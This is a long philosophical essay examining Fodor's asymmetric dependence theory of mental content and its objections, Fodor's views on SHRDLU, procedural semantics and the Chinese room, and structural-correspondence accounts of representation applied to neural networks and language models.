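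These results depend on how we imagine each law failing. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, shows this with mice and shrews. Mice cause MOUSE in two steps: they produce a mousey look, and the look causes MOUSE. Shrews cause MOUSE by producing the same look. If the look stops causing MOUSE, neither animal causes it, so both laws fail together. But if a disease disfigures all mice so that they no longer look mousey, mice stop causing MOUSE while shrews still cause it, so the shrew law does not depend on the mouse law. Fodor gets the result he wants only if the mouse law fails at the second step, between the look and the symbol, and the shrew law fails at the first, between the animal and the look. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against stipulating this, but he doubts that such a stipulation could explain why MOUSE means "mouse".

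Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, raises a similar problem about words. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". Putnam thinks that if pretenders stopped causing its use, that would almost certainly be because the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would not cause its use either. Fodor could reply that people might instead become perfect at spotting impostors, but Putnam thinks this possibility is much more remote. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* concludes more generally that the mechanisms behind the actual laws overlap only in part, and that the laws therefore do not show the asymmetry Fodor needs.

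### Objections and replies

The symbol DOG presumably has some neural vehicle, such as the firing of certain cells, and a well-placed electrode could make those cells fire even if dogs could not. The law that electrodes cause DOG would then not depend on the law that dogs cause DOG, so the second condition would fail. Because electrodes could cause almost any brain event in this way, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued in 1994 that the theory would rarely or never apply to real symbols.

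The best reply is that the second condition covers only things that actually cause the symbol, and most people never have electrodes in their brains. But this has the odd result that a single operation could deprive a patient's symbol of its content. The reply also does not help with random firing of neurons, which happens without surgery. Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999 avoids the difficulty by giving up dependence between laws. On his account, a symbol for a natural kind means the kind that has triggered it most efficiently over the thinker's actual life. If a symbol has occurred on four out of six encounters with one kind of thing and three out of three with another, it means the second kind.

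**Sensory intermediaries.** Dogs cause DOG by stimulating the senses, so Fodor has to explain why DOG means dogs and not the stimulation. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs cause DOG through just one pattern on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing DOG, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs changed their appearance, the pattern would still cause DOG and dogs would not. The link between dogs and DOG therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between the pattern and DOG, so by Fodor's conditions DOG means the pattern.

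In fact there are many such patterns, as well as barks and smells. Dogs would still cause DOG if any one of these stimulations stopped doing so, and each stimulation would still cause DOG if dogs came to look, sound and smell different. So no link is basic to all the others, and the theory assigns DOG no content. In 1990 Fodor gave two reasons for denying that his theory makes symbols mean stimulations. Adams and Aizawa challenge both in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997). A defender can add that almost anything, such as a paw print or a vet's bill, can cause DOG in someone with suitable beliefs. No fixed list of stimulations therefore corresponds to DOG, and the stimulations on any such list share a connection with dogs. This makes it implausible that DOG means a list of stimulations, but it does not show that each stimulation's link with DOG depends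 on the link between dogs and DOG.

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once couldn't tell them apart and called both jade. Suppose someone at that time had a symbol that both minerals caused. If either mineral had stopped causing the symbol, the other would have stopped too. This dependence is symmetrical, so the symbol means neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite". It does not mean "jade" either, because the link between jade and the symbol would fail if either of the other links did.

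By 1994 Fodor had come to dismiss imaginary cases such as XYZ, arguing that the laws of nature rule them out. That reply does not help with jade, since both minerals exist. He could reply instead that his conditions are only sufficient for content, so a symbol that does not meet them may still have content for some other reason. But then his theory would not explain the content of the jade symbol.

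A related problem affects almost every symbol. Wherever there is a dog, there are also undetached dog parts, such as a leg still joined to the rest. No possible situation contains one without the other, so it seems that neither one's link to the symbol "dog" could depend asymmetrically on the other's. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan concludes from cases like this that no available naturalistic theory picks out contents as specific as mental representation requires. Cohen reports that Fodor recognised the problem in 1994 and suggested that the inferences a thinker draws with a symbol could settle which of the two it means.

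**Empty terms.** Unicorns don't exist, so none has ever caused UNICORN. Fodor replied that laws relate properties, and can hold even if nothing has those properties. There might be a law that unicorns cause UNICORN, meaning roughly that they would if they existed. This reply doesn't work for Vulcan, a planet that never existed, because Vulcan would have been an individual, not a property. It also conflicts with a 1990 formulation, quoted by Cohen, that requires some occurrences of a symbol to actually have the right cause. Putnam argues against the reply using the example of witches. He says that a claim about what beings with magical powers would cause doesn't belong to any natural science, and that the notion of such powers may not even be coherent.

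UNICORN could instead be treated as a compound of simpler symbols such as HORSE and HORN, each of which has real causes. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that the concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure, so he could not easily accept this. That leaves his earlier reply that the conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary. Causal theorists usually say the same about symbols for addition and negation, since addition and negation are abstract and cannot cause anything. Fodor described his aim as showing how a symbol could have content, not how human symbols actually get theirs. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this restriction and argues that the theory must be judged by whether the laws behind real people's symbols depend on one another in the required way.

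The most serious objection is that asymmetric dependence may be a result of meaning and so cannot explain it. DOG is a type of brain event, and one would expect many things to be able to cause it independently. If foxes can cause it only because dogs can, the obvious explanation is that DOG means "dog" and people apply it to foxes when they mistake them for dogs. But this explanation assumes the content of DOG, which the dependence was supposed to explain.

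Cummins supports the objection with a story about a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that a girl called Broomhilda, who has never seen one, learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her symbol is linked to shrews only because the tribe wants mice, and to mice only because she trained on shrews. Each link depends on the other, yet her symbol means "mouse". Fodor would reply that only her present dispositions matter, not how she acquired them, but Cummins considers this ad hoc.

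A better defence is to explain the dependence physically. Foxes cause DOG because they reflect light in much the same way as dogs do, which we can say without appealing to meaning. But this leads back to Cummins's two steps. The shared look explains why both links exist, but not why we should break the fox link before the look and the dog link after it. The natural reason is that DOG means dogs and not foxes. Fodor sometimes treated the dependence as a basic fact that need not be explained by what would happen if a law failed. This avoids these questions, but, as Cohen observes, it also makes supposed counterexamples even harder to assess.

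The laws may presuppose meaning too. Cohen argues that one must already know what a symbol means to say which conditions its law requires. For example, looking through a microscope is necessary for a paramecium, a single-celled organism, to cause PARAMECIUM, but it prevents aardvarks from causing AARDVARK. Boghossian (1991) similarly argues in *Naturalizing Content* that Fodor's theory reduces to a theory of ideal conditions, a kind of theory Fodor had rejected.

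Putnam extends the charge to the notion of a cause. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, we say that the valve caused the explosion, although a hole in the side would have prevented it. We choose the valve because of what interests us, and to be interested in something is already to think about it. Fodor can answer that geologists also talk about causes, so a naturalist may too. Putnam accepts that geologists do, but concludes that human interests enter into geology as well.

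### Atomism

Fodor's conditions involve only a symbol, its causes and the laws that connect them, so they place no requirements on the thinker's beliefs. His theory of content is therefore atomistic, which means that a symbol could have its content whatever else the thinker believes. Someone who thinks that dogs are a type of cat can still have the symbol DOG, provided that the right laws connect it to dogs.

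Most philosophers and psychologists have held instead that a concept's content depends at least partly on its role in inference. On this view, someone who has the concept of a dog must be ready to infer, for example, that a dog is an animal. In *Concepts*, Fodor argues that the standard accounts of concepts, as definitions, prototypes or abstractions from systems of belief, are all versions of this idea and are all wrong. He also rejects the view that having a concept is having an ability, such as recognising dogs or reasoning well about them. He holds that to have the concept DOG is to have a particular symbol in one's head. He admitted that practically nobody else in his tradition agreed.

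Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, traces Fodor's position to his rejection of holism, the view that a symbol's content depends on all of the thinker's beliefs. Fodor thought that holism threatened the laws of psychology and led to relativism. Psychologists generalise about people who share a belief, such as the belief that there is juice in the refrigerator. If the content of JUICE depended on everything a person believed, hardly any two people would mean the same by it, and psychologists would have little to generalise about.

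Atomism looks least plausible for things that nobody can see. Physicists detect protons only with instruments and a great deal of theory, so their beliefs are part of what connects protons to PROTON. Fodor accepted this in *Psychosemantics*, but replied that content depends only on whether a reliable link exists, not on the mechanism that maintains it. No particular belief is therefore part of what the symbol means, and two physicists who relied on different theories and instruments could both mean "proton" by it.

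Cummins regards this reply as circular. In the computational theory, people can track protons, or even cats, because they draw inferences from stored knowledge, which consists of representations. Fodor then explains representation in terms of successful tracking. He can describe the link without using a word like "means", but Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition picks something out without explaining what it is. This objection is serious if the aim is to explain what representation is. It is weaker against atomism, because the content of PROTON could still be independent of any particular theory of protons even if maintaining the link always requires some theory.

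So for Fodor, a symbol can have content without being part of a rich model of the world. A creature could think about dogs while knowing almost nothing about them, and correcting its many false beliefs about dogs would not change what DOG means. It would need other symbols to form a complete thought, such as that a dog is barking, but each of those would get its content from its own basic cause. Fodor's 1994 suggestion about undetached parts qualifies this. If a thinker's inferences help settle whether DOG means "dog" or "undetached dog part", then a symbol needs at least some inferential connections to other symbols to have fully definite content, though still far fewer than a model of the world would involve.

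## Fodor on machines

Although Fodor held that thinking is computation, he mostly did not welcome attempts to build thinking computers. He argued that running a program does not make a machine's symbols about anything, and later that the programs of his day explained little about how people think.

### SHRDLU and methodological solipsism

Terry Winograd wrote the program SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. A user typed in English, and the program replied and moved blocks and pyramids around a table. It could stack blocks on request, plan the moves it needed, and report where things were or had been. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd 1973) contrasts this approach with earlier programs, most of which dealt with a single component of language, such as grammar.

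The point of the example in Fodor's (1980) *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* is that the table and the blocks did not exist. Winograd had set up the program's memory to hold the data it would have held if there had been blocks to see and move. All the machine's beliefs were therefore false, and Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Their falsity did not affect how the program ran, because its operations depended only on the form of its symbols.

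Methodological solipsism, a phrase Fodor took from Putnam, is the policy that psychologists should classify mental states without assuming that anything exists apart from the person who has them. It does not require believing in solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists except one's own mind. Fodor argued that anyone who accepts the formality condition has already adopted this policy. In the version that Haugeland reprints, he pictures the mind as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Sense organs add symbols to the tape in response to light, sound and so on. If the sense organs were replaced with a typewriter, and a demon typed exactly the same symbols to deceive the machine, the computation would go on as before. SHRDLU was a real machine of this kind, which researchers had built and regarded as a contribution to the study of thought.

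Fodor did not doubt that people are in touch with a real world. His claim was about what explains a system's next step. He supported it by comparing rules of the form "if P, do this" with rules of the form "if you believe that P, do this". Take the rules "if it is raining, take an umbrella" and "if you believe it is raining, take an umbrella". Someone who goes out without an umbrella, unaware of the rain, breaks the first rule but not the second. Yet nobody could try to follow the two rules in different ways, because the only way to find out whether it is raining is to settle what to believe.

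Another of his examples was a machine that answers questions about baseball. If a user asks which National League pitcher has had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it types that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denied that the machine had referred to Roberts. The programmer can read the output as a statement about Roberts, but that reading plays no part in the computation.

This is hard to reconcile with what he said about SHRDLU. If the baseball machine's symbols are not about Roberts, then SHRDLU's symbols are presumably not about blocks, and a state with no content cannot be a false belief. On the most charitable reading, SHRDLU's states are false as Winograd interpreted them, and Fodor was speaking loosely when he called them beliefs.

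Fodor assumed that his own thoughts about Roberts were about Roberts because of how the two of them were causally situated in the world, but in 1980 he saw no practical hope of a science of such facts. A law connecting thoughts about salt with salt would need a description under which salt obeys laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" would not work, and Fodor thought that even "salt" would not. "NaCl" would, but we owe that description to chemists. Nobody has such a description for most of the things people think about, and Fodor doubted that anyone would produce one for pencils within three hundred years.

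Seven years later he published the theory of asymmetric dependence, which avoids part of this difficulty. It specifies how a symbol's causal links must depend on one another, which a philosopher can do without knowing any chemistry. But it assumes that there are laws connecting dogs, as such, with the symbol DOG. In 1980 Fodor had written that there are no laws about pencils as such, and it is not obvious why there should be laws about dogs.

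### The attack on procedural semantics

Fodor had already criticised AI researchers' views about meaning in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). He objected to procedural semantics, which identifies the meaning of an expression with a procedure that a computer could carry out. SHRDLU took a similar approach, turning the phrase "a red cube" into a small program that searched a list of objects for one that was both a cube and red.

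A computer has to compile such a program, which means translating it into machine code. Fodor objected that translation does not explain meaning. Suppose a computer translates "there is juice in the refrigerator" into machine code. If we interpret the code in the usual way, it is about the machine, for example which number is stored at a certain address, so it does not mean what the English sentence means. If instead the code is about juice, something must make it so, and the translation does not explain what. Fodor added that the same program might serve to play chess or to simulate the Six-Day War, and nothing in the program itself determines which it is doing.

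A procedural semanticist could reply that some procedures involve things outside the machine. The meaning of "chair" might be a routine for recognising chairs through a camera. Fodor regarded this as a return to verificationism, here the doctrine that the meaning of a word is the test we use to tell whether it applies. He thought philosophers had abandoned that doctrine for good reasons, one of which was that most words have no such test.

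Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, complains that Fodor attacked an idealised version of AI and showed remarkably little interest in actual programs. He adds that Johnson-Laird, one of Fodor's targets, had made a similar charge in 1978. The complaint has some force against Fodor's point about verificationism, since a procedural semanticist need not claim that every word has its own perceptual test. It does not answer his point about translation, which applies to any program that only converts some symbols into others.

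### Fodor and Searle on the Chinese room

In the same year as Fodor's paper on solipsism, the philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters that mean nothing to him. The instructions are so good that his written replies look like those of a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of the argument as follows:

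1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Fodor wrote one of the commentaries published with Searle's (1980) *Minds, brains, and programs*. In his reply to the commentators, Searle reports that Fodor accepted his central thesis, that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality, the property of being about something. One would expect this from Fodor's remarks on the baseball machine. But Searle thought a machine would also need causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, whereas Fodor thought adding the right causal links between its symbols and things in the world would be enough.

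Fodor's position is a version of the "robot reply", which concedes that a computer shut up in a room understands nothing, but holds that a computer with cameras and limbs might. Searle answered that however the symbol for egg foo yung is connected to egg foo yung, the connection alone will not give the man in the room knowledge of what the symbol means. If he does learn the meaning, that is because the connection has also produced an understanding of the symbol in him. Searle concluded that symbols and causal connections are not sufficient for intentionality.

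Fodor replied that Searle had considered only one kind of causal link, which runs through a man who sits inside the machine and handles the symbols. Showing that this kind is wrong does not show that every other kind is wrong too. Fodor admitted that he could not say which kind was right. Searle's retort, that the right kind is whatever kind of causation is sufficient to produce intentional content, is true but uninformative.

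Searle's argument relies on the assumption that symbols mean something to an agent only if the agent can interpret them, perhaps by being aware of what they are linked to. A causal theorist should reject this assumption. On Fodor's view, a thinker who has a symbol linked to dogs in the right way can already think about dogs, without inspecting the symbol DOG and working out what it means. If the thinker also had to be aware of the link, that awareness would be another state with content, which we would also have to explain. So the Chinese room does not refute a causal theory of content. But Fodor had no such theory in 1980, and the one he later proposed has the difficulties that Cummins, Cohen and others have raised.

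In a 1991 paper, "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room", Fodor distanced himself from his earlier version of the robot reply and argued that the man in the room is not really running the program. He held that a system runs a program only if its symbols bring about their effects directly, whereas in Searle's story the symbols have their effects only because the man reads them and decides to follow a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Fodor among those who pressed the "systems reply", according to which the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man does not. None of these replies implies that a program is enough for thinking, but they leave open the possibility that a computer suitably connected to the world could think.

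### What paramecia lack

Fodor's discussion of Searle was about what gives symbols their content. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he asked which systems have representations at all. The paper addresses the worry that if we use mental representations to explain how people respond to their surroundings, we should do the same for paramecia, and then for thermostats.

A paramecium may swim towards or away from light, depending on how bright it is. Brightness is a property that figures in laws of nature, and a law connecting brightness with movement could explain what the paramecium does. A person can also respond to a shirt's being crumpled, for instance by ironing it, but being a crumpled shirt figures in no law of nature. Crumpled shirts come in many fabrics, colours and shapes, and share no physical property that distinguishes them from everything else. So a law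 connecting the property directly with the response cannot explain what the person does. According to Fodor, the person's senses register properties that do figure in laws, such as patterns of light. The person then infers that this is a crumpled shirt, and the resulting representation causes the response. Fodor's criterion for having mental representations was therefore the ability to respond selectively to properties that figure in no law.

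Fodor did not apply this test to the machines that interest philosophers now, but we can. A thermostat fails because it responds to temperature, and a law of nature relates temperature to the bending of its metal strip. A chess program passes because it responds to whether a position is checkmate. No law of nature is about checkmate, and the electrical patterns that encode checkmated positions have no simple physical property in common, so the program has to compute from the coded position whether the king can escape. A large language model passes even more easily. It can respond to whether a message is sarcastic or a contract is unfair to the tenant, and these properties are further from physics than being crumpled is.

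Passing the test suggests that the system has representations, but does not establish what they represent. A language model's states might represent unfair contracts, or only kinds of text that people tend to call unfair. The chess program raises the same problem, since Fodor had argued in 1978 that a program by itself does not even determine whether it is about chess.

The test is also open to objection. Every crumpled shirt reflects light in some particular way, so we could in principle explain each response by the physical properties of the shirt that caused it, without mentioning that the shirt was crumpled. Fodor could answer that this would give a separate explanation for every shirt and miss what the cases have in common. His own later work raises a more awkward problem. If the symbol CRUMPLED SHIRT means what it does because of a law that crumpled shirts cause it, then being crumpled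 appears in a law. He would have to restrict the test to laws that do not involve mental states, and justify the restriction.

### Relevance and the frame problem

Machines may be able to have representations, but Fodor doubted that computation could explain what people do with theirs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he divided the mind into two kinds of system. Systems for perception and language are "modular", meaning that most of a person's beliefs do not affect how these systems work. For example, a visual illusion persists after we learn that it is an illusion. The central systems, which form beliefs and make decisions, can draw on anything a person knows. In *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, Rey (2018) contrasts Fodor's proposal of modules with his scepticism about a computational theory of the central systems.

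In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor compared forming beliefs to doing science. A fact about botany may turn out to bear on a theory in astronomy, and nobody can rule this out in advance. Scientists also choose between theories partly by their simplicity and their fit with everything else the scientists accept. No single belief has these properties by itself. Fodor connected such reasoning with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named in 1969. The problem was originally how a program that reasons in logic can represent all the things an action does not change. Fodor understood it more broadly, as the problem of how a system decides which of its beliefs to reconsider.

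Fodor later illustrated the difficulty by inventing a property: a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. A robot that switched it on would turn every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so if it tracked every consequence of its actions, it would have endless facts to update. The robot should obviously ignore fridgeons, but programming it to do so requires a general way of telling which facts are worth tracking, and Fodor thought nobody had one.

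*The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) argues that the computational theory of mind cannot account for all thinking. Suppose you come to believe the sentence "There will be no wind tomorrow." This complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The sentence has the same form in both cases, so its effect on your plans cannot depend on its form alone. Fodor held that computation, as Turing understood it, responds to the form of the particular symbols it operates on. If thinking is sensitive to properties that depend on one's other beliefs, then some thinking is not computation of that kind.

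*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (2008) concludes that Fodor's argument fails. It notes that a property can belong to a whole set of beliefs without varying across contexts, so the challenge concerns only properties that do vary. An obvious reply, even for those, is that a program can compare a sentence with other sentences and so respond to how their forms are related. Fodor anticipated this and answered that a program that had to consult all its beliefs before each step would never finish. If so, his objection is about what is feasible, not what computation could do in principle.

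By 2026, AI agents based on language models were carrying out long programming and research tasks that require them to pick out what matters from large amounts of material, often material their designers had never seen. Their success counts heavily against the view that no computer could do this, since language models run on ordinary digital computers and every step they take is formal in Fodor's sense. Their success counts less against his narrower claim, because these networks do not search a list of sentences for the relevant ones. They learn during training how much weight each part of the input should have in processing the others. Fodor did not think that neural networks could solve this problem, and he seems to have been too pessimistic. A machine's success does not show whether people settle what is relevant in a similar way.

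### Disneyland

Dennett accused Fodor of regarding the whole enterprise of "good old-fashioned AI", which programs computers with explicit symbols and rules, as ill-founded. Green (1996) quotes Fodor's reply, in which he agreed that in a sense he did. He accepted its picture of the mind but thought it had a bad method for turning that picture into science. Physicists, he argued, do not try to build a machine that nobody could tell from the real world during a conversation, and "we do not think of Disneyland as a major scientific achievement".

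As Green explains, Fodor was denying that imitating behaviour is a good way to find out what produces it. He was not rejecting the computational theory, which he still held, or conceding anything to neural networks, which he liked even less. Green extends the comparison to someone who digs up the ground at a perfect Disneyland. They might find the device that shakes it, but they would know the earthquake was fake only because they already knew what causes real ones. Psychologists know much less about the causes of thought than geologists know about earthquakes, so if they opened up a machine that behaved intelligently, they might be unable to tell whether they had found a fake or made a discovery about thinking.

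Dennett found Fodor's attitude baffling in someone who believed in a language of thought, and asked why he did not try to build a better model. He suspected that Fodor had left himself no science to do. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor had said that a successful science needs parts of nature that behave much the same in isolation as they do in their normal setting, and that the central systems have no such parts. Dennett read this as an *a priori* proof that no science of central thinking is possible, and pointed out that philosophers who try to prohibit research in this way have a poor record.

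### Giving up narrow content

In 1987 Fodor still thought that psychologists needed narrow content, the kind that physical duplicates share. By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he had decided that they could do without it. He now held that content is just information, which consists of lawful relations between a symbol and the world.

*Fodor's new theory of content and computation* (Brook, 1997) identifies an old difficulty as the central problem of Fodor's 1994 book, namely whether computational processes could correctly "track" content if content is a relation between the brain and the world. Two cases seem to show that they could not. A person's duplicate on a planet with XYZ in place of water has symbols of the same form as that person's but with different contents, and Oedipus has two symbols of different form for the same woman. Fodor dismissed XYZ as physically impossible and treated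 Oedipus as an exception, since people usually know that two of their symbols stand for the same thing when their plans depend on it. Oedipus did not know, with disastrous results, but a law that holds other things being equal allows occasional exceptions. Fodor attributed the difference between Oedipus's two thoughts to the form of his symbols and no longer counted it as a difference in content.

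The book's title comes from Putnam's admission that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Fodor answered that such a person can still have a symbol that means "elm", because experts can serve as instruments that connect the symbol to elms. Brook argues that Fodor's analysis, once made explicit, turns out rather differently from what Fodor supposed, but does not claim that Fodor's project fails.

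The change matters for SHRDLU, although Fodor did not return to the example in these terms. A real robot with a camera and an arm could run the same program on a table with real blocks. Fodor's 1980 view would let a psychologist classify the two machines' states together, since their symbols have the same form and the same effects on one another. His 1994 view implies that the robot's symbol for a block might mean "block", but SHRDLU's could not. Fodor allowed that a law can hold even if nothing has ever triggered it, as with unicorns, but this does not give SHRDLU's symbol that meaning, because SHRDLU had no camera and a real block beside the computer would not have caused any of its symbols.

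## The rival view: a model represents by sharing the world's structure

On Fodor's 1994 view, SHRDLU's symbols could not mean "block", because no real block could have caused them. But the program's data had much the same structure as a real table of blocks. If a pyramid was on top of a cube in the data, the program could work out that it had to move the pyramid before stacking anything else there, as someone at a real table would. Many philosophers think that such a match can give inner states some or all of their content. On their view, a model represents a situation because relations among its parts match relations among the things in the situation. The idea goes back at least to Craik, and it fits the notion of a world model more naturally than Fodor's theory does.

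### Why a map works

Suppose a surveyor stands on a hill, records the direction and distance of twenty villages, and marks them on paper to scale. A reader with a ruler can now find all 190 distances between pairs of villages, though nobody measured them, because distances on the paper are proportional to distances on the ground. If the surveyor had put one village too far north, the reader would get wrong answers about that village and right answers about the others. The match between map and ground, and the places where it fails, therefore explain the reader's successes and mistakes.

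The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie distinguish two kinds of resemblance. In "first-order" resemblance, two things share a property, as a lemon and a painting of it may both be yellow. Brain states presumably aren't yellow, so this kind of resemblance could hardly explain how they represent lemons. In "second-order" resemblance, two things share only a pattern of relations. For example, the firing rates of some cells could have the same order as the loudness of some sounds, even though the firing itself isn't loud.

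Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the match as a relation-preserving map. Let V be a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and let O be a set of objects with a relation S. A function f from V to O preserves the relation if, for all vehicles a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

On the surveyor's map, f takes each mark to a village, R might be "less than two centimetres from", and S might be "less than one kilometre from". If f takes each mark to a different village and leaves no village out, it is an isomorphism. Representation rarely needs such an exact match, since a useful map can omit villages and get some distances slightly wrong.

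The standard biological example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains "place cells" that each fire mostly when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring locations have strong excitatory connections and tend to fire together, so the connections between cells correspond to how near the locations are to each other. In several models of route planning, the network runs "offline", while the rat is not moving, and uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

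### Why a match is not enough

Structural correspondences are easy to find. We can pair any twenty pebbles on a beach with twenty villages at random, and call two pebbles "linked" if and only if their villages are less than a kilometre apart. The pairing preserves the relation by construction, but the pebbles do not represent the villages, and we could match them to twenty stars in the same way. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

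The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore adds that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that it succeeds at its tasks because of the match. Williams divides this condition into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its vehicles. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their shades might correspond to something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the match must explain the system's success. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this could not help the frog catch flies. If the models of route planning are right, the rat's place cells meet both requirements.

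The condition also affects how researchers should look for representations. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) criticises searching the brain for whatever neural structure best matches the structure of experience, because later processing may be unable to use that structure. The same criticism applies to searching a neural network's activations.

Exploitation helps answer Fodor's objection that resemblance runs in both directions and representation does not. The rat uses its cells to find its way around places, not the other way round. Structural theorists have to admit that the direction here comes from use and not from structure, but they can still hold that the structure explains how the use succeeds.

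Defenders of the structural view also need an account of error. In 1996 Cummins, a critic of Fodor's theory, distinguished what a representation means from its target, which is what the system applies it to on a given occasion. A hiker who takes a map of one valley into the next has an accurate map of the wrong place. The map's structure determines its content, the hiker's use of it determines its target, and the error is a mismatch between the two. This avoids the disjunction problem in its original form, since the content does not depend on what causes the representation. But Cummins must still explain, without appealing to meaning, how a system inside a brain comes to have one target and not another.

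Some critics object that even the exploitation requirement is too easy to meet, because plants have internal clocks whose phases match those of the day and guide the movement of their leaves. This is a good objection to structural correspondence as an account of minds, but a weaker one to the working definition of a world model, which does not require a system to have a mind.

### Which corner is which?

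Suppose a system has sixty-four inner states, and the relations among them match adjacency on an 8×8 Othello board. This match does not settle which state stands for which square. A square board can be rotated or reflected in eight ways that keep neighbours next to each other, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, and each gives a different assignment of states to squares. For example, the state that stands for a1 under one assignment stands for h8, the opposite corner, under another.

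| Symmetry | Corner a1 goes to | Opening discs keep their colours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | a1 | yes |
| Half turn | h8 | yes |
| Quarter turn clockwise | h1 | no |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | a8 | no |
| Reflection, left to right | h1 | no |
| Reflection, top to bottom | a8 | no |
| Reflection in the a1–h8 diagonal | a1 | yes |
| Reflection in the a8–h1 diagonal | h8 | yes |

On an empty board, a state for a corner could stand for any of the four corners. The opening discs reduce the eight possible assignments to four, but the state we wanted to call "a1" could still stand for h8. The rules of the game do not remove this ambiguity. Black can begin on d3, c4, f5 or e6, and the four remaining symmetries turn each of these moves into the others. Any complete game has a mirror image that is also legal.

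A structural theorist might reply that most of the world is less symmetrical than a board. A good map of Europe, for example, fits the coastline in only one way. This reply has some experimental support. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, mention attempts to match images with text from structure alone, without paired examples, but point out that these worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of a hundred image categories. However, a structure that fits Europe in only one way would fit an exact duplicate of Europe equally well, as Fodor's argument about the tiger and its double suggests.

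The obvious way to break the tie is to link particular states to particular squares. If one state is linked to f5, the squares for all the other states are fixed too, because every symmetry except "no change" moves f5 somewhere else. Any other square off the two long diagonals would work as well. A structural theory therefore needs only one link and the pattern, whereas a theory like Fodor's would need a separate causal link for each of the sixty-four states.

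Shea's own view seems to allow for such links. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* quotes his definition of a structural representation, on which a relation among vehicles represents a relation among the things those vehicles represent. Each vehicle must therefore itself represent something. Place cells fit this description because each one responds to a location. The connections between cells add information about how the locations are related.

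This brings back part of a causal theory, along with part of its main difficulty. If bad light sometimes makes a disc on f6 trigger the state for f5, we have to say why that state does not mean "f5 or f6". The structure helps here because another state already occupies f6's position in the pattern, and "f5 or f6" is not a square, so the disjunctive content fits the pattern badly. Structure cannot help where two candidates have the same pattern, as the squares of a board and their written names might. In Fodor's theory the link runs from the world to the inner state, but it can also run the other way. A player's state might stand for f5 partly because it makes the player put a disc there.

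### Conceptual roles and neural state spaces

Conceptual role semantics also derives content from relations among inner states, but the relations are inferential, and nothing outside the thinker has to match them. For example, a symbol means "and" if the thinker is disposed to combine any two beliefs with it and to infer each of them from the combination. In 1986 the philosopher Ned Block defended a version in which a symbol's meaning depends on both its role in thinking and its relation to the world. In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea to language models. They argued that meaning does not require reference, since many meaningful words refer to nothing. They also argued that we can find out what a model's states mean only by examining how they relate to one another, so the fact that engineers trained the model to predict words would not settle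 the question.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that conceptual role semantics leads to holism, which Fodor rejected because hardly any two people would then share a concept. To avoid holism, defenders of the theory have to specify which inferences fix the content of DOG. The natural choice is inferences that hold by meaning alone, such as the inference from "dog" to "animal". But many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is a principled line between these and ordinary beliefs about dogs. Fodor and Lepore also argued that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts, but its inferential role may not come from the inferential roles of its parts. For example, someone might think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking this of cows or of brown things in general.

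With Block's second factor, two people with different beliefs about dogs could still both refer to dogs. But Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, sets out a dilemma for this proposal. If the two factors always agree, one is redundant. If they can disagree, the theory needs to say which one determines what the symbol refers to, which was the original question.

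The philosopher Paul Churchland answered holism differently, by replacing sameness of content with similarity. He treated the activity of a neural network as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit, and the content of a concept as its position in that space. People with different beliefs might then have concepts in similar positions. Fodor and Lepore replied that positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Two brains do not have the same number of neurons, and saying that a dimension in each stands for redness assumes the sameness of content that Churchland hoped to do without.

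Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare networks whose dimensions differ. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying the input coding and the number of units. They then gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. Networks with different codes and sizes were often very similar by this measure. In 1998 Churchland used the result to reply to Fodor and Lepore, who remained unconvinced.

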